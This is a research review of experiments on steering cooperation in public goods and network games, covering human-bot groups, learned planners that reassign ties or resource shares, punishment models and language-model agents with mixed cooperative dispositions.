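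The second clue is that participants could not tell the bot's tokens from anyone else's. If "others" meant only the average of the two people, the coefficient of 0.14 would imply that each extra token from either of them raised a participant's next contribution by 0.07 tokens. A bot that gave 100 tokens instead of none should then raise that contribution by 7 tokens, but the confidence interval allows at most 4.54. This clue is weaker because the 0.14 is uncertain.

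The variable also appears to be the average of the three groupmates' contributions rather than their total. With the average, the coefficients predict that contributions settle at about 43 tokens, close to the reported median of 41. With the total, they would predict 84.

### How much one bot could have changed

The following figures are new calculations from the published coefficients, assuming that "others" is the average of all three groupmates. If the bot gives 100 tokens instead of none, that average rises by 33.3 tokens, and each participant gives 0.14 × 33.3 = 4.7 tokens more in the next round. Participants also respond to their own and each other's higher contributions, so the increase grows over several rounds to

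4.7 ÷ (1 − 0.28 − 0.14 × ⅔) = 7.4 tokens per person

The three participants together would give about 22 more tokens in response to the bot's 100, a marginal effect of 0.22. In the averaging model, the marginal effect is 0.80 for random groups of imperfect matchers.

An effect of 0.22 would have been easy to miss. It corresponds to an average difference of 6.3 tokens per person over the ten rounds, while participants' own averages had a standard deviation of about 21. With around 79 people per bot strategy, a direct comparison of the always-giving and free-riding bots would be significant only about half the time. Reaching the usual 80% power would take about 170 people per strategy.

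Even these figures are optimistic because they assume that participants in the same group contribute independently. Mutzner and colleagues count about 40 independent observations for each combination of label and strategy, but the 236 participants formed only about 79 groups, or 13 per combination. Their regression has no term for the group. If groupmates' contributions had a correlation of 0.3, the chance of detecting the effect would fall to about a third.

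We can also estimate the bot's effect by adding back the influence attributed to "others" in the regression. By this estimate, the always-giving bot raises each participant's next contribution by 4.7 − 1.1 = 3.6 tokens compared with the free-riding bot, with an interval of roughly −2 to 9. That interval corresponds to a long-run marginal effect between −0.1 and 0.4, so the experiment is compatible both with no steering and with twice the effect predicted from the coefficients. Allowing for the correlation within groups would widen the range, but probably not as far as 0.80.

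Steady givers had a larger marginal effect, 0.5 to 0.8, in Weber and Murnighan's anonymous groups. This could be because members were able to see that these givers kept contributing, or because each contribution returned two thirds of its value to every member instead of three eighths.

The regression gives some indication of the participants' types because it allows the strength of each person's response to others' giving to vary. The standard deviation of these responses was about 0.14, as large as the average response. If the responses follow a bell curve, about one participant in six either did not respond to others or gave less when others gave more, and another one in six responded at least twice as strongly as average. A bot that always gives might therefore have had a considerable effect in a few groups and none in others.

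Other experiments with bots also had conflicting results. Tsvetkova, Yasseri and colleagues (2024), in *A new sociology of humans and machines*, review network experiments in which a few covert bots that always cooperated raised cooperation, especially when they were spread out among many people. But in another experiment, several well-dispersed covert bots did not raise it, whether they always cooperated or reciprocated. Hybrid groups with identifiable bots did no better than groups of only people.

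### The AI label and the norm measures

Average contributions differed by 0.49 tokens between the two labels (90% confidence interval −3.92 to 2.94), although Mutzner and colleagues had expected people to give less with an AI in the group. Because the whole interval lies within 5 tokens of zero, they conclude that the labels were equivalent within that limit, but they had not preregistered the test or the limit. The label still made no significant difference without the 44 participants who had doubted what they were told about their group.

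A bot's switch from giving nothing to giving everything should change a participant's next contribution by 4.7 tokens. That is just within the limit of 5 tokens, or 5% of what each person could give, so the immediate effects of the most generous and the most selfish bot would count as equivalent.

For steering, it matters more whether the label changes how strongly people respond to others. The estimated difference was only 0.02, but the confidence interval was wide (−0.14 to 0.11), so the response with a human label could be anywhere from close to zero to almost twice as strong as with an AI label. Mutzner and colleagues also limit their conclusion to settings where people see only totals, because participants couldn't tell which tokens came from the supposed AI.

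After the games, participants rated how socially acceptable different contributions were, from 1 to 4. Giving nothing scored 1.3, giving 25 tokens 2.38, giving 50 tokens 3.21, and giving either 75 or 100 tokens about 3.45. A steering agent that gives everything therefore goes well beyond the point where people stop seeing larger contributions as more appropriate.

The median participant believed that others had given 40.8 tokens and that the group expected a contribution of 45.6. These answers hardly differed between labels. The paper does not compare them between bot strategies, so we cannot tell from them whether a generous bot changed what people thought they ought to give. Participants also played one round of a two-person game with someone they believed was a former groupmate. Those who had given more in the group were more likely to cooperate, but neither the label nor the bot's strategy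 made a systematic difference.

### Bots that people can identify

When people play in pairs, they can see exactly what a bot does, and whether it is labeled a bot or a person matters much more. *Evidence of spillovers from (non)cooperative human-bot to human-human interactions* (Harrell and Traeger, 2025) describes two experiments in which a total of 4,171 people played ten rounds of a two-person game with a programmed partner. The instructions called this partner either a bot or another participant. The partner always cooperated, always defected, chose at random or played tit-for-tat. Participants then played ten rounds with a new, human partner.

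People cooperated less with partners labelled as bots. The gap widened over time when the partner always cooperated, which suggests that people are more willing to exploit a generous bot than a generous person. A steering agent that contributes regardless of what others do may therefore lose influence if people know it is a bot.

The first partner also affected how people treated the second. The next table shows results from the second experiment, which paired people regardless of their earlier experience. An odds ratio above 1 means people were more likely to cooperate. The last column is our own calculation for someone who would otherwise cooperate half the time.

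| First partner | Odds ratio for cooperating with the new partner | Chance of cooperating |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperated, compared with random choices | 1.60 | 62% |
| Played tit-for-tat, compared with random choices | 1.93 | 66% |
| Labelled as a bot, compared with human | 0.74 | 43% |

The effects of strategy and label did not interact significantly, so we can multiply their odds ratios. Someone whose first partner was a bot that always cooperated would then cooperate with the new partner 54% of the time, little more than after a supposed human who chose at random. After a tit-for-tat bot, the figure would be 59%, so steering people by responding to their choices carried over slightly better than steering them by cooperating unconditionally.

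The benefits also faded quickly. The effect of a partner who always cooperated had disappeared by round 3 with the new partner, and that of a tit-for-tat partner by round 5. Partners who always defected had no effect at first, but from round 4 on, people who had met them cooperated less than those whose partner had chosen at random. In a population that keeps forming new pairs, a free rider's influence could therefore last longer than an unconditional cooperator's, which would need constant renewal.

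Harrell and Traeger adjusted these estimates for how much each participant had cooperated with the first partner. The estimates therefore leave out any carry-over from habits formed in the first ten rounds, and a cooperative partner's total influence may be larger than estimated. The negative effect of the bot label appeared in both experiments. Lower empathy seems to explain part of this effect, since people reported less empathy towards a partner they knew was a bot, and those who reported less empathy cooperated less with the next person.

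### When other members may use AI

An AI can affect cooperation without being a member of the group. In *Cooperation and Coordination When Others May Use AI*, Atella-Suri and Kube (2026) had people in Bonn play a single-round public goods game in groups of four, with 20 tokens and a return of 0.4. They compared 81 people in groups where nobody could consult AI with 80 people who could not consult it themselves but knew that some groupmates might.

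| | Nobody may use AI | Others may use AI |
|---|---|---|
| Average contribution | 9.53 | 7.39 |
| Conditional cooperators | 73% | 80% |
| Free riders | 12% | 13% |
| Contribution expected from others | 7.79 | 7.28 |
| Contribution that others would consider appropriate | 8.64 | 6.61 |

Contributions were 22% lower when others might use AI. The evidence is moderate, because the preregistered one-sided test gave p = 0.042 and a two-sided test would give about twice that.

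When others might use AI, the shares of conditional cooperators and free riders did not differ significantly, but conditional cooperators responded less strongly to others' contributions, with the slope of their contribution tables 0.14 lower. In the averaging model, a steering agent could therefore lose influence even if every member keeps the same type. In a group of four with three conditional cooperators, lowering the slope from 0.8 to 0.66 reduces the marginal effect of steering by almost a third, from 1.71 to 1.18. With two conditional cooperators and a free rider, the effect falls from 0.73 to 0.56.

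Lower expectations of others' giving explain little of the fall in contributions. Expectations were only half a token lower, so people who matched them exactly would have given half a token less, a quarter of the observed fall. What people thought others would consider appropriate fell by 2 tokens, which points to a weaker social norm. Participants also felt less close to groupmates who might use AI. But they reported these beliefs after contributing and may have adjusted them to fit what they had done.

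Atella-Suri and Kube also asked two language models for advice on the same game, 100 times each. ChatGPT 5.3 Instant recommended giving nothing in 95 runs. Gemini 3 Fast recommended giving nothing in 43 runs and everything in 54. If people followed this advice, the number of free riders in a group could depend on which model its members used.

### Helpful bots in a contest

A generous example can also backfire when players compete. In *Stigmergic influence of simple bots on human cooperation in digital environments*, Bassanetti, Cezera and colleagues (2026) had groups of five search a table of 225 cells for high hidden values. In each of 20 rounds, players opened three cells and rated each with up to five stars. Everyone could see which cells had collected the most stars. Players earned points for the values they found but were paid according to their rank within the session, so helping others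 find good cells could cost them money.

The researchers sorted people by how their ratings varied with the cells' values. Collaborators gave better cells more stars, defectors gave them fewer, and neutrals rated good and bad cells about the same. These profiles differ from the types in the public goods game because a defector misleads the others, while a free rider only withholds help. Even neutral players can help, because they return to good cells and add stars to them.

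In the main conditions, each of 115 participants unknowingly played with four bots. Participants scored higher when more of the bots were collaborators, from 31% of the maximum with four defectors to 56% with four collaborators. But they also became more likely to mislead the others with their ratings. Reliable ratings from the bots gave participants good information to exploit, and giving misleading ratings in return could protect their advantage. When most of the bots were defectors, participants more often gave honest or neutral ratings.

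Participants collaborated most with bots that left a few clear marks in the table by rating only cells worth more than 50. An informative example may therefore encourage collaboration more than a merely frequent one. However, only 20 people played with these bots and 10 with four ordinary collaborators, so the difference could be due to chance.

Steering by example fails in this contest because players are paid by rank, and free riders have little to do with it. A player paid by rank gains nothing from an increase that benefits everyone equally, whereas in the public goods game each member keeps their share of the pool whatever the others earn. In a team that rewards its members by rank, an agent that helps others should expect to be exploited unless a planner changes the rewards.

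### An agent that only talks

Renoux, Correia and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Agent-Based Feedback on Prosociality in Social Dilemmas*, tested an agent that commented on a game without contributing. In their Pest Control game, five farmers received five coins a year for 15 years and could pay into a common fund to stop a spreading pest. According to the rules, a fund of c coins stopped the pest for that year with probability

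0.2c ÷ (1 + 0.2c)

If each farmer paid 3 coins, the chance was 75%. In reality, each of the 265 participants played with four scripted players who gave about 3 coins a year, and the spread of the pest was also scripted.

A virtual character called Pat the Bot appeared after six of the years. It gave some participants messages about the shared problem, such as how a larger fund reduced the risk. Others received messages about strategies and their consequences, including how contributions affected their own bonus. A third group received both kinds, and a fourth never saw the character.

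| Messages | Coins given in the year after a message | Coins left at the end |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.22 | 35.69 |
| Shared problem | 3.62 | 30.51 |
| Strategies | 3.13 | 36.85 |
| Both | 3.37 | 32.54 |

Renoux and colleagues conclude that messages about the shared problem worked only briefly, because final coin totals did not differ significantly. But the averages show little sign that the effect faded. Participants who received these messages finished with 5.2 fewer coins than those who received none, so they gave about 0.35 coins more per year over the whole game, close to the 0.40 extra coins they gave immediately after a message.

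The results probably differ in significance because the tests counted observations differently. The published statistic for contributions after a message is possible only if each person's six decisions were treated as separate observations, which exaggerates the evidence. The test of final amounts used one observation per person.

The analysis also left out 75 people whose answers after the game suggested that they had misunderstood the rules. Messages about the shared problem repeated some of those rules. The two groups that received these messages had 76 and 85 people left, compared with 51 and 53 in the other two, so most of the excluded people had probably not received them. This imbalance could create a difference in average contributions even if the messages had no effect.

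Reminding people of a shared danger is a promising but uncertain way to steer cooperation through messages. The scripted players could not read the messages or respond to a participant's higher contributions, so the experiment did not test whether the effect of a reminder would spread through a group of real conditional cooperators.

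## Experiments with planners that change ties, shares or penalties

Bots that contribute or talk depend on people responding to them, which free riders don't do. A planner can instead move a free rider to another part of the network, withhold their share of a common resource or charge them for keeping their money.

In the averaging model, these measures affect a steering agent differently. Suppose Ana is a steering agent who always gives 1, Ben and Carla each give 80% of the others' average, and Dev is a free rider. The table shows new calculations of where contributions settle if a planner does nothing, moves Dev out of the group, or fines him so heavily that he gives his whole token.

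| What the planner does | Ben and Carla give in total | Dev gives | Marginal effect of Ana's giving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.73 | 0 | 0.73 |
| Moves Dev out | 1.33 | – | 1.33 |
| Fines Dev | 1.45 | 1 | 0.73 |

Moving Dev out nearly doubles Ana's influence, because his contribution of zero no longer lowers the average that Ben and Carla see. The fine produces more giving but doesn't change her influence, because Dev responds to the fine and not to her.

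### Bots that suggest whom to drop

Shirado and Christakis (2020), in *Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups*, ran an early test of changing ties with 1,024 people in 64 networks of 16. In each of 30 rounds, players either paid 5 cents per neighbour to give each neighbour 10 cents, or gave nothing. Each round, a random 5% of the pairs in each network also got a chance to make or break a tie. In this experiment, a "defector" is anyone who gave nothing in the previous round, so a defector may be a free rider or a discouraged conditional cooperator.

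In most networks, each person started with one bot and an average of 4.4 people as neighbours. Some of the bots always gave and also offered their neighbour an extra chance to change a tie. The table shows how many people cooperated in the first and last rounds, with eight networks per row.

| What the bots suggested | First round | Last round |
|---|---|---|
| No bots | 65.1% | 36.4% |
| Making or breaking a tie at random | 67.2% | 68.1% |
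| Connecting to a cooperator | 69.9% | 31.7% |
| Cutting a tie to a defector | 60.4% | 79.4% |

Bots that always gave or played tit-for-tat, without suggesting any changes to ties, hardly slowed the decline. Changing ties therefore worked better than setting an example or responding to others in the same game with the same number of bots. The networks in the last row started with low cooperation by chance, so part of their rise may be a return to normal, but they finished well above the average starting level of 68%.

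Cooperation held steady even when the suggestions were random, so letting people choose their neighbours more often may account for much of the benefit. Introducing people to cooperators failed because it gave defectors more people to exploit. A cooperator pays 5 cents a round for every neighbour and gets nothing back from a defector. Shirado and Christakis also found that people with more neighbours were less likely to cooperate, unless enough of those neighbours cooperated.

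In a further experiment with 128 people, a single bot with five ties raised cooperation. If a neighbour defected, the bot cut the tie and connected to a cooperator. If a neighbour cooperated, the bot suggested dropping any remaining ties to defectors, and offered an introduction to another cooperator only when the neighbour had no such ties. In later rounds, more than half of the bot's suggestions were introductions, which had failed when bots made them from the start. By comparison, reciprocating bots had to fill a third of the network in the earlier example from Fu and colleagues' model.

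The suggestions to cut ties also worked when people knew which neighbours were bots. In other experiments, people exploited a generous partner more readily if they knew it was a bot. But a cooperator saves money by dropping a defector, no matter who suggests it.

### A planner that kept defectors connected

Three years later, McKee, Tacchetti and colleagues (2023), in *Scaffolding cooperation in human groups with deep reinforcement learning*, used separating cooperators from defectors as a baseline and found a policy that worked better. Their game had the same payoffs and networks of 16 people but lasted 15 rounds. A planner saw the whole network and everyone's last choice, then recommended ties for players to make or break, though players could refuse.

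The planner was a neural network that learned by trial and error with simulated players. The researchers fitted these players to human data and gave each a different inclination to cooperate. This population was more varied than the one Kulkarni and Brunswicker's agent trained on, although all the simulated players used the same formula to respond to their neighbours.

About 70% of people cooperated at the start. The final rates were:

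| Planner | People | Cooperation in the last round |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended no changes | 176 | 42.8% |
| Made random recommendations | 208 | 57.0% |
| Separated cooperators from defectors | 176 | 61.2% |
| Trained planner | 208 | 77.7% |

Separating the two kinds of player slowed the decline but did not reverse it, as it had in the 2020 study. The two versions differ, since this planner also connected cooperators to each other and had half as many rounds.

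The trained planner treated defectors differently depending on whom they were connected to:

| Pair | Recommended a missing tie | Recommended cutting an existing tie |
|---|---|---|
| Two cooperators | 99% | 3% |
| A cooperator and a defector | 58% | 50% |
| Two defectors | 0% | 100% |

Early in the game, the planner often connected defectors to cooperators. Later it did this less often and recommended cutting more of these ties. Cooperators ended up at the well-connected centre of the network. Most people at the edge were defectors with a few neighbours, nearly all of them cooperators.

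This arrangement may work because the planner does not need to know anyone's type. A discouraged conditional cooperator at the edge sees almost everyone giving and has a reason to start giving again, while a free rider in the same place exploits only a few people. A defector with three cooperating neighbours earns 0.30 a round, the same as a cooperator with ten neighbours of whom eight cooperate.

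To check what made the planner successful, McKee and colleagues wrote a simple rule that imitated it using only the players' last choices and the round number. The rule recommended cutting a tie between a cooperator and a defector 5% of the time in the first round and 72% in the last. In a test with 224 new participants, it did about as well as the trained planner. Cooperation declined under a planner that created equally dense networks regardless of anyone's choices, and it fell steeply under one that connected people as much as possible.

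The bots in the 2020 experiment connected defectors to cooperators too, but they only added ties. The trained planner also cut every tie it could between defectors and became stricter as the game went on. These differences may explain why the two results seem to contradict each other.

### Withholding a share and then giving it back

A planner that controls a resource can also set how much each person receives. Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*, using groups of four with a common pool of up to 200 units. In each round, the planner divided units from the pool among the players, who kept some and returned the rest. Returned units grew by 40%. If the planner hands out the whole pool, players have to return about 71% of the units to keep the pool from shrinking.

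This method only works if the planner can withhold the resource from individuals, which nobody can do with a stable climate.

Sharing the pool equally doesn't penalize a player who returns nothing, while sharing it in proportion to what each player returned shuts that player out for good. Suppose four players receive 50 units each and return 40, 30, 30 and 0, and the pool then holds 140. An equal rule gives everyone 35. A proportional rule gives them 56, 42, 42 and 0, so the fourth player has nothing to return in the next round and receives nothing from then on.

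Koster and colleagues trained a neural network to maximize the total that players kept over the whole game, using simulated players that imitated people's choices in earlier games. They then compared the network with three fixed rules, with 40 groups of new participants for each. The table shows how many groups kept the pool going for all 40 rounds.

| Rule | At least one player still receiving units | All four still receiving units |
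|---|---|---|
| Equal | 5% | 5% |
| Half equal, half proportional | 30% | 30% |
| Proportional | 60% | 0% |
| Trained planner | 65% | 55% |

The paper describes the last figure, 55%, as a share "of these" surviving games. No whole number of the 26 surviving games gives 55%, but 22 of all 40 groups does, so the table treats it as a share of all groups. Players kept about 150% more in total under the trained planner than under the proportional rule, and the amounts they kept were more equal.

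The planner usually withheld units from people who returned nothing for one to five rounds, then made them a generous offer. It was stricter when the pool was low and shared more equally when the pool was large. A player's share under the proportional rule depended on what they had just returned, while the planner's offers better predicted what players would return next. This suggests that the planner used generous offers to draw people back in.

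The researchers also imitated this policy with a formula. It mixes the equal and proportional rules, and the weight on the equal rule is

w = (pool ÷ 200)²²

When the pool is full, everyone gets the same share. At 190 units, the weight on equal shares, w, is 0.32, so someone who returned nothing still gets about 15 units, a third of an equal share. At 140 units, that person gets almost nothing. The group therefore rebuilds the pool with the people who contribute before it readmits the others. In a second experiment, the formula and the trained planner did equally well. In a third, a retrained planner produced somewhat more than the formula, but with less equality.

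In a fourth experiment, groups played three games in a row. The total players kept rose from game to game under the retrained planner and fell under the proportional rule, so the planner's success did not depend on players being new to it. All participants came from Britain or the United States.

Oin, Zou and Wang (2026), in *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games*, extended the idea to networks of overlapping pools. Equal sharing drove cooperation to almost zero, proportional sharing held it at about half, and a trained planner brought it close to 100%. The best simple rule protected players with few ties from running out of resources, rewarded contributions from those with a moderate number, and kept the best connected from accumulating too much. The simulated players copied strategies with higher payoffs, so it is unclear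 whether people would respond the same way.

### How one player can decide the outcome

Fines and other penalties can change which players determine a group's behaviour. Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, explain this with a model in which some people care about equality. Such a person loses α for each token by which the others are ahead on average, and β for each token by which the others are behind on average. The model assumes that people dislike being behind at least as much as being ahead, so α is at least as large as β, and that β is below 1.

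The following calculations apply the model to the first section's four-player game. If the other three players each give a token and Ana keeps hers, she gains 0.6 compared with giving, but ends up one token ahead of each of them, which lowers her utility by β. She therefore gives if β is at least 0.6.

Now suppose Dev cares only about his own income and gives nothing. If Ana keeps her token too, she gains 0.6 and is no longer behind Dev, which is worth another α/3 to her. She also gets ahead of Ben and Carla, which costs her 2β/3. She will give only if

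2β/3 ≥ 0.6 + α/3

Since α is at least as large as β, this would require a β of 1.8 or more, which the model rules out. So one selfish player is enough to stop three fair-minded ones from giving, even if all three would have given without him.

Punishment can reverse this. Suppose any player can pay 0.2 tokens to reduce another's income by one token, Ana is the only fair-minded player, and the other three care only about their own income. If Dev keeps his token while everyone else gives, Ana is willing to punish him as long as her α is above 1.5. She will take away 1.25 tokens, just enough to eliminate his lead over her. That is more than the 0.6 he gained by keeping his token, so he will give if he expects the punishment. Ana alone can therefore get all three selfish players to contribute fully.

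The threat of punishment works only if some people are already giving. If nobody gives, nobody is ahead of Ana, and she has no reason to punish anyone. A group can therefore stay at either full contributions or none. *Deep mechanism design* (2025), an overview of planners that learn, describes the same problem with shared resources such as fisheries, where a planner may help a group reach the better of several stable outcomes. A steering agent that gives from the beginning could also help by setting a standard for others to enforce.

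There is evidence that people enforce such standards. Fehr and Gächter (1999), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, found that people punished free riders heavily even though doing so cost the punishers money and brought them no material benefit. The further free riders fell below the group's standard, the more others punished them. A steering agent that raises the standard may therefore also increase the punishment free riders face.

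### Who punishes, and whom

If a planner lets group members punish one another, free riders may do some of the punishing too. Weber, Weisel and Gächter (2018), in *Dispositional free riders do not free ride on punishment*, classified people as conditional cooperators or free riders, then had them play a public goods game. The free riders contributed only when others could punish them, but they punished about as much as the conditional cooperators did.

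The fairness model may explain this, because α and β can vary independently. Someone with a low β does not mind being ahead and keeps their money when they can. If the same person has a high α and has contributed to avoid a fine, they will resent anyone who has not. Free riders can therefore help enforce contributions, even though they would not contribute voluntarily.

People may treat machines differently from people. Makovi, Bonnefon and colleagues (2025), in *Rewards and punishments help humans overcome biases against cooperation partners*, had 1,988 people play 20 rounds in groups of four, with 20 tokens a round and a multiplier of 1.6. The researchers led some to believe that their three partners were machines, but everyone played with people. Any difference therefore came from what participants believed and not from how machines play.

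In some groups, members could pay 4 tokens after each round to give another member 12 tokens, to take 12 away, or to do either. The table shows how much less people contributed when they believed that all their partners were machines.

| What members could see or do | Gap in tokens, 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|
| See the group's total | 2.4 to 4.0 |
| See each contribution | 1.5 to 5.8 |
| Also reward | 2.2 to 5.9 |
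| Also punish | 1.0 to 4.2 |
| Also reward or punish | −1.5 to 2.3 |

Rewards and punishments each raised contributions, but they closed the gap only when combined. When people thought their partners were machines, those who had received two or three rewards tended to give less in the next round, as if testing whether a smaller contribution would earn the same rewards. They did not do this when punishment was also possible. Makovi and colleagues found this pattern after looking at the data, so it needs a new test.

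In another comparison, without rewards or punishments, people who believed that only one or two of their partners were machines gave as much as people in all-human groups. This is encouraging for attempts to steer a group with a single artificial agent, and it is consistent with the small effect of the AI label in Mutzner and colleagues' experiment.

Members used only 2% to 4% of their opportunities to punish. A player who keeps all 20 tokens gains 12 by doing so. One punishment cancels that gain, and a second turns it into a loss. The threat of punishment may therefore have worked even though members rarely carried it out. Punishing rarely also saves the group tokens, since each punishment costs it 16 in total, while each reward adds 8.

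### Steering people whose types are unknown

A planner rarely knows how each person will respond to a reward or a penalty. Huang, Thoma and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Steer Markovian Agents under Model Uncertainty*, study planners that must learn this while steering. Their planner pays simulated agents to change their behaviour, gets only one attempt with each group, and tries to reach its goal without paying too much.

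In one test, two agents could hunt together for a high payoff or settle for a lower one that depended less on what the other agent did. The agents learned either slowly or fast, and the planner did not know which. The table shows how often the planner reached the goal with each of three strategies and how much it paid.

| Planner's strategy | Slow learners | Fast learners |
|---|---|---|
| Designed for slow learners | 99%, cost 10.6 | 100%, cost 8.2 |
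| Designed for fast learners | 13%, cost 7.6 | 100%, cost 5.6 |
| Updates its beliefs while steering | 87%, cost 10.5 | 99%, cost 6.1 |

A planner wastes money if it overestimates how hard it is to change people's behavior, and usually fails if it underestimates this. A planner that updates its estimate avoids most of both errors, though it still failed with slow learners about one time in eight.

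A second test used ten agents and rewarded the planner only if all ten cooperated. Each agent could be one of three types, so there were 59,049 (3¹⁰) possible groups. Some agents were greedy and slowed down once their payments passed a certain level, in order to be paid for longer. Below that level they behaved like ordinary agents, so small payments did not reveal them. The planner learned to choose payments that exposed the differences between types. It identified the types almost perfectly within 30 of its 500 steps, while a planner that varied its payments at random needed more than 300.

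Mixed groups of people pose a similar problem, as do groups of language models whose manager does not know their dispositions. A planner that excludes everyone who gives nothing will never learn which of them are discouraged conditional cooperators. Koster and colleagues' planner made generous offers after an exclusion. Such offers could serve as a test, because a discouraged cooperator would return much of the offer and a free rider would keep it.

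Huang and colleagues assume that the planner's list of possible types includes the true one, and that all agents respond to payments in some way. *Steering No-Regret Agents in MFGs under Model Uncertainty* (2025) considers very large populations and does not assume that the planner knows what agents want. It proves that a planner can learn this while steering, with its average error and average overpayment shrinking towards zero over time. But the proof requires agents who learn well enough that, in the long run, they do about as well as if they had used the best fixed strategy throughout. People in a ten-round experiment may not learn that well.

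### Exclusion, mistakes and fairness

Mistaking a player's type does the most damage when exclusion is permanent. Suppose each player in the common-pool game accidentally returns nothing once in 50 rounds on average. The proportional rule would permanently exclude a player after one such round. After 40 rounds, 55% of players would be excluded, and only about 4% of groups would still have all four members. If exclusion lasted three rounds instead, a typical player would miss only two or three of the 40 rounds.

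Leniency also puts cooperators at a disadvantage. Under the trained planner of McKee and colleagues, defectors on average never earned less than cooperators. The formula that Koster and colleagues tested gives free riders a full share whenever the pool is full, so the people who filled it get no more than the free riders.

Although the retrained planner produced more, participants still rated that formula as fairer and easier to understand, and more of them wanted to play with it again. This may be partly because the instructions described how the formula worked but gave only the planner's goal, so we cannot tell whether people preferred the rule itself or having it explained.

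Consent is also a difficulty. Players in the common-pool game had no say in what they received, while players in the network game could reject any recommendation. McKee and colleagues suggest also letting people opt out of dealing with a planner altogether. That would not fully protect someone whom a planner had wrongly marked as a free rider, because the planner could still persuade that person's neighbours to cut ties. In Shirado and Christakis's game, a bot needed to persuade only the neighbour, since one person could end a tie without the other's agreement.

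## Groups of language models with mixed dispositions

A planner has to guess people's types, but researchers can set the mix of types in a group of language models by choosing which models join or by telling an agent in its prompt how to behave. However, the results are specific to the models and prompts tested, and all the models in these experiments are older than the leading ones in use in December 2026.

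### Which models free ride

Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, had seven copies of one model play a 15-round public goods game with 20 tokens a round. In each round, every agent first chose between a group whose members could reward and punish one another and a group where they could not. Copies of Meta's Llama-3.3-70B gave 18.7 tokens on average. Those of OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model that works through intermediate steps before it answers, gave an average of 5.4, and 69% of their contributions were 5 tokens or less.

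*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) compared models with and without reasoning in a single-round game where each agent gave everything or nothing. The table shows how often the models gave in 100 trials.

| Models | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (GPT-4o, o1) | 96 | 20 |
| Google (Gemini 2.0 Flash) | 100 | 2 |
| DeepSeek (V3, R1) | 23 | 0 |
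| Anthropic (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) | 99 | 93 |

Reasoning reduced giving in every row, but by very different amounts, and DeepSeek's V3 seldom gave even without reasoning. Whether a model reasons is therefore a poor predictor of its type.

Li and Shirado also put GPT-4o and o1 in groups of four, in every possible mixture, for ten rounds. GPT-4o gave less over time when o1 was present, and its giving fell further when there were more copies of o1. o1 gave more over time when GPT-4o was present. Both models therefore behaved somewhat like conditional cooperators that start at different levels of giving, although o1 looks like a free rider in a single round. In groups with two of each, 57.5% of agents gave at first and fewer than half gave at the end. If the agents had exactly matched what others gave, the rate would have stayed near 57.5%, so they gave somewhat less than they saw others give,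 as most people do.

However, models that start out like people are not necessarily good stand-ins for them. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, Bin Tareaf (2026) compared open models with published human results. In the public goods game, eight of eleven models contributed close to human levels in the first round, but none matched the level at which human groups end. In another game, one model's cooperation fell by 58 percentage points when the prompt listed the same two actions in the opposite order.

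### Do models respond to their partners?

*Cooperation Without Adaptation* tested whether models in groups of six follow a generous example. Each player had 40 units and could give 0, 2 or 4 in each of ten rounds. If the group gave less than 120 in total, everyone risked losing what they had kept. In some games, one model played with five scripted partners who always gave 4 or always gave 0.

The next table shows how much the model gave while the outcome was still open. We calculate that the outcome stayed open for about six rounds with either kind of partner, so the two columns are comparable.

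| Model | Partners always gave 0 | Partners always gave 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7.7 | 14.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 13.6 | 10.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 8.5 | 4.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 17.8 | 12.3 |
| Grok 4.20 | 19.6 | 16.7 |

Claude Haiku gave more when its partners were generous, but the other four models gave less, so an agent that always gave the maximum might have lowered their contributions. Giving less makes some sense in a game with a target, because generous partners leave less of the target for others to meet. But none of the models found the strategy that would earn the most. Their contributions barely changed with the risk of loss, and Qwen and Grok kept giving large amounts after the outcome could no longer change.

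For four of the models, the type of partner explained 69% to 92% of the variation in contributions across the games with fixed partners. So the models respond to others, but a steering agent would have to learn separately how each one responds.

In *SODE*, Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026) studied how models respond to resilient cooperators, players who cooperate steadily but retaliate against defection, and who kept cooperation from unravelling in groups of people. Five copies of a model played ten-round prisoner's dilemmas in pairs. In some groups, they prompted two of the five to keep cooperating, to punish a defection only briefly, if at all, and then to try cooperating again. The other three received no such instruction.

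Jung and colleagues also measured how much more each model cooperated with a generous programmed partner than with an exploitative one. This difference may explain why the resilient cooperators helped only some models.

| Model | Extra cooperation with a generous partner | Change in the other three's cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +0.53 | +0.14 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | +0.33 | +0.12 |
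| Gemma-3-12B | +0.07 | −0.09 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | +0.02 | +0.01 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.12 | −0.12 |

Only the two models that distinguished most clearly between partners became much more cooperative. The averaging model would predict this, but five small models are too few to establish a pattern. Qwen, DeepSeek and Olmo are reasoning models, so a model that tends to free ride may still respond to others.

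### One defector or two

Seyedin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*, mixed models from six companies in a public goods game with five players, 20 tokens a round and a multiplier of 1.6. When copies of a single model played without talking, Claude and GPT-4o gave about half their tokens, while Alibaba's Qwen gave nothing and xAI's Grok very little. Seyedin and colleagues call Qwen and Grok defectors.

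The cooperation rate counts any contribution above zero as cooperation, so a group whose members each gave one token would score 100%. Claude scored 100% with and without public messages, although the messages doubled its average contribution from 10 tokens to 20. The scores are also unstable. Groups of Gemini scored 96% in one experiment and 55.5% in another with the same conditions.

The next table shows mixed groups that could talk but had no manager. Each mixture played only two games of 20 rounds, and the last row combines four mixtures.

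| Group | Cooperation rate | Average contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Four Claudes and Qwen | 99.5% | 19.5 |
| Grok and four cooperative models | 99.5% | 18.2 |
| Qwen and four cooperative models | 85.5% | 17.1 |
| Grok, Qwen and three cooperative models | 80.5% to 90% | 12.5 to 16.8 |

Seyedin and colleagues conclude that a group can keep one defector in check but not two. In the groups that included both Qwen and Grok, those two models drifted towards giving nothing by round 20. The other three members mostly kept giving, so the group as a whole did not drift towards zero.

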